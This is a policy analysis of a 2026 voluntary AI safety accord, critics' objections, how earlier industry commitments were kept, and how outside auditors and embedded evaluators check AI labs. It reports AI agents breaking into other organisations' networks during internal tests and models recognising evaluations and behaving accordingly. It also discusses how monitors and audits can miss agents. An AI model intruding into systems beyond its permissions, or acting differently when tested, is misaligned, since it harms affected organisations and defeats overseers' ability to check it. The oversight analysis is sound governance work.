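On 18 November, eight days after issue #85 and the day before Anthropic went public, the center took a much harder line on the company by releasing *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. They write that the company uses its image of safety to win over investors, staff and ordinary people, although it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges". They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

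The Center for AI Safety's press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), said that the center had "joined" the coalition. This understated its role, since Hiscott and Hendrycks wrote six days later that the center had led the statement, which by then had more than 1,000 signatories. The signatories included Miotti and Aguirre, but also Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. People with such different aims can't have signed for the same reasons, so the list is better evidence of distrust in Anthropic than of support for any remedy. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) called the result an acrimonious split between the company and the safety movement that helped create it.

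Constantin (2026) reported in *'Not a safe AI company': MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic* that one of the center's charges is that Anthropic weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 by dropping its unilateral commitments to pause. Anthropic had invented this kind of voluntary policy, which the center had called unenforceable in 2024.

The charge is in tension with the Team Human campaign, though, which tells visitors that "no one can stop alone". If that is true, a promise to pause alone would never have achieved much, and Anthropic might fairly say that it only admitted this. The two positions are consistent if the center's real objection is that Anthropic won trust with the promise and kept using its reputation for safety after withdrawing it. On that view, a company's promise can do harm even if it doesn't change the company's behavior, because investors, staff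 and legislators relax.

Singling out Anthropic may also discourage its rivals from making commitments, since a company that never promised to pause cannot be accused of dropping the promise. The accord's vague wording already suits a company that wants to promise little.

Anthropic had signed the accord seven weeks before the statement appeared, but the statement's signatories did not mention it. The omission alone is weak evidence of what they thought of the accord, since people making an accusation rarely include points in the other side's favour. But they could also have used the accord to support their accusation, for instance by demanding that Anthropic name its external auditor and publish the findings before it sold any shares. Instead they urged the public to reject what they called the company's "reckless attempt to amass power".

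## The case that a voluntary pledge is not enough, and the replies

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, writes about the regulation of technology companies for the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, and is not part of the safety community. His objection to the accord would apply equally well to a railway or telephone monopoly, so someone who thinks AI will never escape human control could accept all of it.

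Wheeler objects that the companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Scope means which models and risks the checks cover, and scale means how much checking anyone does. Suppose a company pays an auditor to spend two weeks a year testing whether its public chatbot refuses to help with biological weapons. The auditor never looks at the agents that engineers run in internal tests, where the summer's break-ins started. The auditor could truthfully report that the controls work, and the company could say it had kept its promise. Catching liars would not prevent this, because neither would have to lie.

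Wheeler, in *The empty national AI policy framework*, had already made a broader argument against an earlier Trump policy. "Power does not regulate itself," he wrote, and he asked whether AI's rules would be written by the people who hold power over it or by democratic institutions that answer to the public. Better drafting would presumably not satisfy him, because the companies could sign a detailed accord with deadlines and still rewrite it once complying became expensive. Google and Meta, which signed the accord, give Brookings unrestricted funding, so any bias from that money should have made him less critical of the companies.

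Lina Khan, who until 2025 chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection and competition agency, calls self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure" in ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). She points to social media companies, which a decade ago also suggested that existing rules did not fit their new technology and that they would police themselves.

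Her comparison is a little unfair to the AI companies. Social media companies often made money from harmful content because it kept people watching. OpenAI earned nothing when its agents broke into strangers' networks, and it faced lawsuits and a public backlash. Self-interest should therefore do more to make AI safe than it did to make social media safe, although it is still a poor guide to harms that fall mainly on other people.

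Critics who say the accord lacks compulsion mean different things. It has no penalty, no enforcer, no common standard, no public reporting and no duty to stop when a control fails. Some replies to these complaints are much better than others.

### Penalties and enforcers

Alex Pascal, executive director of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society at Harvard, told Rugaber and colleagues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers can reduce the risks, because the public bears the consequences of developers' unsafe decisions.

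Economists make the same argument about pollution. Suppose a month of extra testing costs a company $50 million and prevents accidents that would do $200 million of harm on average. If the company expects to bear only a tenth of that harm, testing saves it $20 million, so it skips the tests. It would run them if the law made it pay for all the harm. A "morally binding" promise changes this calculation only for executives who already care about the $180 million of harm that falls on others.

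Liability works worst for the disasters that the safety community fears most. No company could pay for the damage from an engineered pandemic, and no court can award damages after human extinction. That is a good reason for rules that apply before a company trains or releases a model, in addition to penalties afterwards.

The accord's supporters have offered two replies. Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "consequences" for companies that break the agreement, but according to Görgen he did not say what they would be. David Sacks said, as Basu reported, that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety. Sacks has a point, because companies that have signed will find it harder to blame a customer or the government the next time an agent escapes control. But accepting responsibility can mean taking on a task or bearing the consequences of failing at it. The signatories did the first,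 and Sacks did not explain what would make them do the second.

Görgen makes the most direct complaint about enforcement, that no public authority can impose sanctions. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues more mildly that self-regulation will work only if backed by binding enforcement or federal oversight. The "or" leaves room for a compromise. An official who could read every audit report and question the auditors would provide oversight even without the power to fine anyone, and a White House that dislikes regulation might find that easier to accept.

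Trump's own answer was that the Justice Department and the FBI would handle any regulatory issues, Görgen reports. Those agencies have real powers, but they mostly enforce criminal law, and the main federal law against hacking punishes people who break into computers intentionally. That law fits a human hacker much better than a company whose agent accidentally entered someone else's system during a test.

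Khan thinks the companies' lack of intent may not protect them for ever. She pointed to reports that they were "very much on notice" that their systems could behave like this. She also said that a pattern of dangerous behaviour, with the companies still developing agents in the same way, raises serious questions about whether their leaders are responsible. A court may eventually agree with her, but only after the break-in has happened, whereas an enforcer of the accord could have asked about the missing safeguard beforehand.

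### Who writes the standards

The lack of a common standard is the complaint closest to Wheeler's, because without an outside standard a company can choose its own scope and scale. This complaint also gets the best reply. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord was meant to balance regulation with the freedom innovation needs, and that innovation includes work on making models safer. Tests for dangerous behaviour go out of date quickly. A law that prescribed the tests of 2025 might have barely covered swarms of agents passing messages to each other.

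Londono (2026) makes a related case in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation. The title refers to the accord's other name, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Londono considers the accord "in many ways a positive step" that charts a path towards a standard for self-regulation, though he thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. He would presumably have objected to a licensing law, yet even he treats the standard as something still to come.

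Görgen reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been meeting since July, before the accord was signed, to create a standards body provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hoped to launch by early 2027. Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the laboratories would have to create it without the government. Nobody had said whether the accord's own meetings on standards would absorb this body or run alongside it. Meta, xAI and Nvidia were not in that group, so the six signatories could end up following two different standards, with the companies most willing to accept strict rules all under the same one.

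At a summer meeting of the G7, a group of rich democracies, AI executives proposed sharing some oversight duties with governments through a common framework for setting standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) advised the leaders in July to accept if government and civil society joined the process and the resulting standards were enforceable. This would keep the companies' expertise without giving them final control. It answers Narayanan's worry, since engineers would still write most of the technical detail and could revise it. It also answers much of Wheeler's, because the companies could no longer lower the standard by themselves.

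### Reporting failures, and stopping after them

Görgen has the most evidence for his point about public reporting. In June an OpenAI agent broke into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system. OpenAI learned of this in August but told the Australian government only on 10 September, through a public mailbox. A few days later it left the case off a list of incidents published alongside its own protocol for reporting them. The accord would not have required OpenAI to do better, because reports under it go to the board.

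A duty to report would not have been enough in another of Görgen's cases, because OpenAI had missed the intrusions at the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, discovered them. Critics who want public reporting therefore also need outsiders who can look for problems themselves.

Companies can fairly reply that publishing a weakness before fixing it helps attackers. That justifies delaying publication or reporting confidentially to a public body, but not telling only the board. The administration appears to have accepted part of the point. In mid-October, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that a new federal task force had asked one of its members to set up ways of reporting incidents.

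The complaint about stopping comes mainly from the safety community, most of whose members had stated their demands before the accord. Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, had called for a ban on superintelligence, and Yudkowsky and Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had argued for an international ban in their book. Aguirre had welcomed the calls for pacing at the United Nations.

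*Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the weekly AI briefing *Transformer*, reported that leaders of the major AI companies had called for slower development and urgent federal legislation, and that Trump had responded by denouncing a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. Shakeel Hashim, who edits *Transformer*, called this stance "terrible policy". He wrote this eleven days before the signing, so he was not judging the accord itself, but the accord gave the executives neither slower development nor federal legislation. Under it, a company that discovers a failed control can tell its board, start work on a fix and carry on training the model in the meantime.

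The companies reply that they stop when they need to. On the day of the signing, Altman told CNBC that OpenAI was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model", and OpenAI had halted a rollout the day before. These decisions are real and probably cost the company money, but other evidence suggests that OpenAI does not always stop when it needs to. According to Görgen, the internal warnings that its executives dismissed were that nobody was adequately monitoring new models during tests. The employees were told that the tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. OpenAI also admitted to a new intrusion on 20 September, weeks after it had announced new safeguards.

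A duty to stop would take the decision about whether to stop away from people with a release date to meet. But it would also give a company's managers a reason not to look very hard for failures, since every failure they found would halt the company's work. The duty would work much better alongside an auditor whom the company cannot steer away from bad news, so the complaints about stopping and about standards are difficult to address separately.

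### Whether "a start" leads anywhere

Dario Amodei conceded most of these complaints when he called the accord "a start." On this view, the signatories have agreed that controls should exist and that outsiders should check them, and both can be made compulsory later. He seems to have meant it. According to Görgen, Amodei took suggestions for a draft bill on catastrophic risks to John Thune, the Senate majority leader, the day before the signing.

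Whether a weak agreement proves to be a start depends on people other than Amodei. A writer in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, had concluded from an earlier fight over a draft executive order that under this administration voluntary policy "isn't the floor" but the ceiling. Opponents had attacked that draft even though it was voluntary and explicitly ruled out a licensing system. If the writer was right, the accord is about as much as this White House will accept. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, also took the signing to mean that the United States would keep relying on self-regulation. Basu, however, read the sentence about codification as leaving a tougher federal regime possible.

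The *Lawfare* view seems closer to the administration's attitude in September. But it is a judgement about one White House, and a later president or Congress could use the accord in ways this administration does not intend. Six companies have now signed a statement that outside audits and board oversight are reasonable to ask of them, so they would find it awkward to tell a future congressional committee that the same steps are unworkable.

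Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang instead defended the accord as a way to win public trust. Open Magazine reported that Zuckerberg stressed the need for public confidence that the technology works as intended. Huang said that "safety is how trust is earned". This commercial argument is sensible but limited. Customers will not give an agent they fear access to their files and bank accounts, so companies have a reason to make agents safe even if no law requires it.

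But customers can only reward the safety they can see. If audit reports stay with the board, companies with poor controls can say they have been audited, just as those with excellent controls can. Hashim and colleagues cite a poll in which 60 per cent of the electorate thought AI executives were telling the truth about real dangers. That is a surprising amount of trust in the executives' warnings, but people who believe the warnings may still doubt that the executives have the dangers under control.

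### Competition with China

Trump's argument against restrictions is that the United States is in a race. According to Rugaber and colleagues, he said on the day of the signing that the race would have a winner and a loser and no "second place". This counts against binding rules only if they would slow American companies noticeably, the American lead is small enough to lose that way, China would keep going at full speed, and losing the lead would be worse than the accidents the rules prevent.

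The first of these claims is a weak argument against most of what the critics want. An agency could fine a company for not hiring an auditor without delaying any company that has one. Writing up an incident takes someone days or weeks, and a common standard might save work. A duty to stop is different, because a pause of several months could matter in a close race. Someone who takes the race seriously could therefore oppose the duty to stop and still support everything else the critics want, except publishing details that would help a rival.

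Trump undercut the claim about the lead when he said that "we're leading by a lot". The lead also depends on keeping secrets. Hashim and colleagues reported that security researchers used Claude to hack into OpenAI in September and reached many of its algorithmic secrets. A foreign intelligence service that did the same would have kept quiet about it. Binding security rules could do more for the American lead than another month of development would.

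It is harder to know what China would do. The American and Chinese governments had agreed a week before the accord to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, so some cooperation was possible. Trump then told reporters that he "didn't want to do anything, because we're leading", and The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) contrasted his attitude with the progress at his summit with President Xi. American leaders cannot find out whether China would join a slowdown if they assume it would not and refuse to negotiate one.

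A defender of the accord could also say that six signatures now are better than years of waiting for an international agreement. That is a fair reply to anyone who would do nothing until there is a treaty, but few of the critics would. Khan and Pascal want American law, which Congress could pass without China's agreement. Khan compared AI with railways, pharmaceuticals and nuclear power, all of which the United States regulated at home while other countries were also developing them.

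### What the law can do with a public promise

The accord is not enforceable, but a company that makes a public promise can still get into legal trouble over it. The FTC enforces a US ban on deceptive business practices. It has to show that a company made a claim that was likely to mislead reasonable customers and that mattered to their decisions, but not that anyone meant to deceive. So a company that falsely tells customers it has an external auditor may be breaking the law, even though no law requires it to hire one.

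The FTC usually responds to a company's first offence only with an order, and the large penalties come when the company breaks it. In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of telling users that they could keep information private and then sharing it anyway. Facebook settled and accepted an order to keep its privacy promises. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. Eight years passed between the accusation and the fine, which is a very long time in AI.

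ABC News reports that in the week of the signing, the FTC confirmed a broad investigation into several AI companies for possible deceptive acts and harm to consumers. Khan advised taking this with "a huge grain of salt", because the agency's current chair has said that Trump alone decides what it does. If she is right, the FTC is unlikely to act against companies over an accord that the president has praised.

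State attorneys general do not answer to the president, and states have their own consumer-protection laws. Hashim and Irwin reported that eight attorneys general sued OpenAI in October over claims that ChatGPT harms minors, and modelled their suit on New Mexico's case against Meta. Although the suit does not concern the accord, it shows that several states will take an AI company to court under ordinary consumer law, and they could do the same over a false claim about safety audits.

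Investors could also sue for their losses if a listed company falsely told them that an outsider checks its models and its share price fell when the truth came out. But courts tend to dismiss cases that rest on vague or boastful language, and the accord has plenty of it. A judge could decide whether an auditor exists, but would struggle with whether a company's controls are "robust".

The legal risk is therefore greatest for the companies that disclose the most. A prosecutor can check a company's claims about who its auditor is, which models the audit covered and when the next audit will take place, but can check almost nothing in a statement that only repeats the accord's wording.

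## How earlier voluntary commitments were kept

All six companies that signed the accord had made voluntary promises about AI safety before. All except xAI made eight commitments to the Biden White House in 2023. All six also joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. So there is some evidence on whether these companies keep promises that nobody enforces.

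### The promises of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House's voluntary commitments in July 2023. A White House fact sheet lists the eight companies that followed in September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple joined in July 2024.

The White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* (2023) has three parts. Under safety, the companies promised to "red-team" their models (attack them on purpose to find dangerous behaviour), partly with outside experts, and to share what they learned about risks with each other and with governments. Under security, they promised to protect the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy to run it) and to reward outsiders who report flaws. Under trust, they promised to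 mark AI-generated sound and images, publish a report on each significant new model, study harms such as bias, and build AI that helps with problems like cancer and climate change.

Biden's officials called the promises "only a first step" towards binding obligations. Biden issued an executive order on AI in October 2023, but Trump revoked it in January 2025, and Congress never passed a law to replace the promises. The companies had said they intended the promises to last until regulation took over, so five of the accord's signatories were arguably still under the old commitments when they made the new ones. *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), an Associated Press report carried by PBS, pointed out the main weakness on the first day, which was that nobody had settled who would audit the companies or hold them accountable.

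### How the companies scored

The White House set up no way to check whether the companies kept their promises. The most thorough check came two years later, when the academics Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 signatories in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 smaller promises, each taken from the original wording. A company got one point for a promise if, by 31 December 2024, it had published enough evidence that it was keeping that promise, and none otherwise. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis did not count. Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every promise, making 480 judgements each, and the whole team then settled the disagreements.

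The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first and Apple last, with 13 per cent, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent and those that signed in September averaged 45. The five that later signed the accord mostly did better than the rest (all figures are percentages):

| Promise | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Nvidia | All 16 |
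|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 100 | 100 | 67 | 67 | 67 | 35 |
| Sharing information | 100 | 100 | 75 | 75 | 25 | 53 |
| Protecting model weights | 67 | 67 | 33 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 34 |
| Marking AI-generated content | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 92 |
| Public reporting | 71 | 100 | 86 | 71 | 86 | 64 |
| Research on harms to society | 75 | 50 | 100 | 75 | 25 | 55 |
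| Helping with society's problems | 67 | 0 | 67 | 67 | 33 | 35 |
| Overall | 83 | 80 | 77 | 67 | 50 | 53 |

(The paper also gives the average for model weights as 23 per cent. The difference is due to Palantir, which has no points in the text and full marks in a table. It is the lowest average either way.)

Companies did best on commitments that placed little burden on them. All 16 reported what their models can do, which also helps them advertise. The high score for marking content is partly an artefact, because companies that made no audio or image models automatically received full scores. The eight that did make such models averaged 84 per cent, which is still the best result for any commitment.

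The companies did much worse on promises that would give others power over them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. Only Google and Inflection showed that they had given their trust and safety teams, which handle product misuse, enough resources or authority to act.

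### What the scores leave open

A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, since only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. This is most plausible for the security of model weights, where a detailed account of a company's defences would help a thief. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each published something about their defences, so secrecy probably doesn't explain all eleven zeros.

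A point may also be weak evidence that a company kept its promise, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when the company was also doing something that worked against the promise. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse material.

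The two scorers agreed on only 76 per cent of their first judgements, while random guessing would have produced agreement on about half. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to vague wording. Each promise is worth 3.3 percentage points, so a single judgement separates OpenAI from Anthropic and their order means little.

The larger problem is that the study measures what companies did without showing whether they did it because they had signed. The researchers suspect that the July signatories scored higher because their business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the scores are weak evidence about *p*, the increase in the chance of full compliance, because a company could score 80 per cent without having changed anything.

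A high score also doesn't mean that a company is safe. OpenAI and Anthropic came first and second, but in 2026 agents from both broke into other organisations' systems. This shows that a company can keep most of the 2023 promises and still lose track of its agents. The promise to red-team covered major public releases, while many of the break-ins started in tests. The break-ins don't show that the two companies' practices were worse than Nvidia's, since companies with more capable agents have more to contain.

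### The Seoul commitments

Under the more demanding Seoul commitments, each signatory was to publish a safety framework, a more general name for a responsible scaling policy, by the next summit, in France in February 2025. The text, reproduced in the policy archive AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), also commits each company "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it cannot keep the risks below the thresholds in its framework. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio particularly welcomed this promise, but said that formal regulation would have to back it up, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

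Sixteen organisations signed at first, and the number later rose to twenty. Eight of the twenty had not published a framework by late 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). These included Mistral, IBM and all three Chinese companies. The other twelve, listed in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, include all six of the accord's signatories, so these six at least published what they had said they would.

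The frameworks themselves are less reassuring. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded all twelve against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere's lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. They acknowledge that this is a harsh standard for a young field, so they also calculated that a company copying the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median.

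These grades measure how much the companies promised, but the wording of the promises often makes it impossible to tell whether they were kept. Most frameworks use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps such as pausing development, and do not specify who makes the final decision. Several measure a model's risk relative to competitors' models, so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) adds that outsiders often cannot tell whether companies follow their frameworks.

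### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic had made the clearest promise to stop. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, it committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as the AI governance research organisation GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0 of the policy, released on 24 February 2026, dropped this commitment.

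Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the world could end up less safe. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) reports that the company also said the industry had not reached the consensus on risks it had hoped for. Firstpost quoted another statement attributing the decision to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. The new policy contains industry-wide recommendations, a safety roadmap, and risk reports with provision for external review.

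The argument has some force, but Anthropic already had strong rivals in 2023, and there was no federal AI law then either. A promise to pause is only useful when a company has a strong reason not to pause, and Anthropic withdrew this one as growing competition strengthened that reason.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would release models when it found its own arguments for release reasonable. But he appreciated the honesty. He thought openly breaking a commitment showed more integrity than silently breaking it later, and that changing the policy quietly just before a release would have been especially bad. The Center for AI Safety was less forgiving, and made the change part of its case against Anthropic in November.

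The change is also in some tension with what Anthropic promised in Seoul about the worst case. The Seoul text lets signatories change their approach if they publish their reasons. Anthropic published its reasons and can fairly say that it followed the procedure, but a commitment that companies can drop this way does little to constrain them.

Nine months later, on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). This was a smaller step than Anthropic had once promised, because the old promise covered training as well as release. The pause is still good evidence that a company's leaders can choose caution at some cost to the business. It is weaker evidence that voluntary commitments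 work, because Anthropic had already given up the commitment when it paused.

### The accord next to the 2023 text

The accord improves on the 2023 text mostly in how a company supervises itself. The board committee and the instruction to fix whatever the internal checks find are new, and the internal checking team is nearly so. The closest 2023 commitment to that team was a vague promise to empower trust and safety teams, and Google is the only accord signatory that earned the point for it. Stelling and colleagues found that seven of the twelve frameworks got no marks for involving internal auditors, so the accord calls for something that many companies had not even put in writing.

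The first layer covers training, which the 2023 promise did not. The clause on hacking also goes beyond the earlier text, which called for companies to test whether models could copy themselves or control physical systems, but not to make sure that models stayed out of other people's networks.

The accord's outside check, however, is narrower in one respect than the 2023 commitment, in which the companies promised to have independent experts help attack the models themselves. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that the accord's auditors would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. The accord's wording, as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), is less ambitious: the auditor assesses "whether the controls, monitoring,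 and detection are operating as intended". An auditor could do that without attacking the model. All five companies that signed both texts had already earned the point for external red-teaming by the end of 2024, so any of them that hires an auditor only to read procedures would be adding a weaker check than the one it already had.

The 2023 signatories also agreed to share information with governments and to work with academics and civil society, whereas the accord's signatories agreed only to meet regularly about standards and best practices. The accord's list of dangers leaves out radiological weapons, self-replication and harms to society, which the 2023 commitments named, though its phrase "areas like" could cover them. Microsoft and Amazon signed in 2023 but are not among the accord's six signatories.

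The accord leaves out several of the earlier promises. Most people worried about catastrophe won't mind losing the promise to help with society's problems, and marking AI-generated images has little to do with agents that break into networks. Leaving out the promise to protect model weights is much more serious. It was the worst-kept commitment of 2023, and stolen weights would let someone run a dangerous model outside all four layers.

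The other serious loss is public reporting, which the accord does not provide for. Its signatories declared that the four layers would give the public confidence that the technology is operating as intended, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). But anyone repeating the 2025 study for the accord would depend entirely on what the companies chose to disclose.

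Wang and colleagues ended their study with three recommendations for future commitments, and the accord mostly does not follow them. The first was to word commitments precisely and define what counts as enough evidence. The accord has no such definition, though its provision for a board committee is more specific than the 2023 promise to protect children. The second was to tailor commitments to each kind of company, but the accord applies the same four layers to a chip designer and a chatbot developer. The third was to let the public verify compliance, for instance through a report six months after signing.

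### Which reading the record supports

The record favours the sceptics, though not those who think companies ignore what they sign. The leading developers did most of what they promised in 2023, at least where it was easy or suited them, and all six of the accord's signatories published the frameworks they had promised in Seoul. But Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, the most demanding of these commitments, under competitive pressure.

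If the accord follows the same pattern, most signatories will name a board committee and an auditor, with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google ahead of Nvidia. There will be much less public evidence that any of them fixed a costly problem because an auditor found it. A board committee that delayed a profitable model because of an auditor's finding would break the pattern.

The best evidence for the hopeful reading is that, according to GovAI, the frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Amodei's idea that a voluntary agreement can be "a start" therefore has a precedent, and those laws followed fairly quickly. But the White House that collected the 2023 promises never got its federal law, and it wanted one far more than the present White House does.

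California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear. The fines give companies a reason to write vaguer frameworks. But a signatory that wrote the accord's four layers into its framework might be fined in California for ignoring them, and a company that meant to keep its word would lose little by including them.

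## Whether outside auditors can check the companies

The academics who scored the companies on their 2023 promises could use only what the companies chose to publish. An external auditor could read the logs and question the engineers, so external auditing is the part of the accord that relies least on trusting the companies.

### Auditing controls and testing models

An audit starts from a company's claim, for example that it monitors every agent it runs internally and that an engineer responds within an hour when one reaches the open internet. An auditor would want to know whether the monitor could catch such an agent, or whether a clever one could switch it off. She would compare the places where the company runs agents with the places the monitor covers. She would read a sample of past alarms to see how quickly anyone responded, set off a few herself, and come back months later to see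 whether the company had fixed what she found.

Sampling works less well here than it does for company accounts. If an auditor picks 300 agent runs at random and the monitor worked in every one, she can be about 95 per cent confident that it fails in fewer than 1 per cent of runs. (A monitor that failed in 1 per cent would pass her check only about one time in twenty, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.) That is good enough for expense claims, but a company with a million runs a week could still have thousands of unmonitored runs, and a single one is enough for a break-in.

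So an auditor also has to attack the controls. METR's *Updates* list two three-week exercises of this kind from 2026. In one, a METR employee attacked part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. In the other, a METR employee and someone from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling untrustworthy AI, attacked OpenAI's monitoring. The testers found new vulnerabilities at both companies. These small exercises are probably the closest anyone has come to the audits the accord calls for, and METR did the one at Anthropic six months before the accord.

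Testing a model is different from auditing a company, because the tester needs the model and a good set of inputs but can mostly ignore the company. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) reduces a safety test to the question "Given a specific input, did the model do the right thing?" Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models before release. For GPT-5, the tests included hacking, deception and planning laboratory experiments.

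On the day of the signing, Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Apollo is an evaluator that studies whether models secretly work against their developers. It pointed out that a model can do serious damage while only the company is using it, and that much of the risk depends on the company's procedures. It also noted that a model may recognise a test and behave accordingly, a problem called "evaluation awareness". The summer's events support Apollo's argument, though Apollo has an interest in it because it wants to be the kind of evaluator it recommends.

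An audit has the opposite weakness, because it can find every control working even if the model would do something terrible once it got past them. A company that hires only one kind of outsider, as the accord allows, leaves half of the checking undone.

### What an auditor needs

Logs rarely record why somebody overruled a warning, so an auditor needs to talk to staff as well as see the systems. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes "embedded" evaluators who work inside the company, observe models during training, follow the decisions about them and speak to employees directly. Such an auditor might have heard about the internal warnings that OpenAI's executives dismissed, which an auditor who received only documents would probably have missed.

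Several signatories had already given outsiders a good deal of access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' raw "chains of thought", the reasoning they write out before answering. xAI and Nvidia did not take part.

Companies have a legitimate reason to be careful about giving auditors access, because an evaluator that holds several companies' secrets is an attractive target for spies. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models earlier in the year and had later probed its public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

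Auditors also need a standard to audit against. Anthropic conceded in September that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. The AI Evaluator Forum has published a standard called AEF-1, but it covers the conditions under which evaluators work, not how good a company's controls have to be. Until there is a standard for those controls, auditors mostly have to measure a company against its own policy. They can find that the company broke its promises, but they have no agreed basis for finding that the promises were too weak.

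Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture, a consulting firm, to evaluate it, and has admitted that pooled or government funding would be better. A fixed fee does not remove the conflict of interest, because a firm that delivers bad news may not get the next contract. Under pooled funding, companies would pay into a common fund and someone other than the companies would choose the auditor.

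METR and Transluce avoid the problem by taking no payment from the companies they assess, though they accept free computing. They still depend on those companies to give them access again. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, a large sum for a nonprofit, but Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. The auditors that companies pay could therefore easily have the most staff.

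Finally, an auditor must be free to publish. Companies have legitimate secrets, but that hardly justifies letting them remove the auditor's conclusion or hide that something was removed.

### METR at Anthropic

On 12 September, Amodei promised to give evaluators desks, access badges and a view of Anthropic's training and safety procedures, and to let them publish their key findings without Anthropic editing them (Ough, 2026, *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?*). Altman and Musk expressed support within hours.

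On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access", and mentioned both Amodei's promise and the accord. The team's six members have company equipment and workspace. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's other evaluators, including Accenture and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, get less access and narrower rights to publish.

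Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges is right, and banks have no such power over their supervisors. Removing METR would embarrass Anthropic, which gives it a real reason not to, but Anthropic would be most tempted to do it when METR had found something more damaging than that embarrassment.

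### Four assessors at OpenAI

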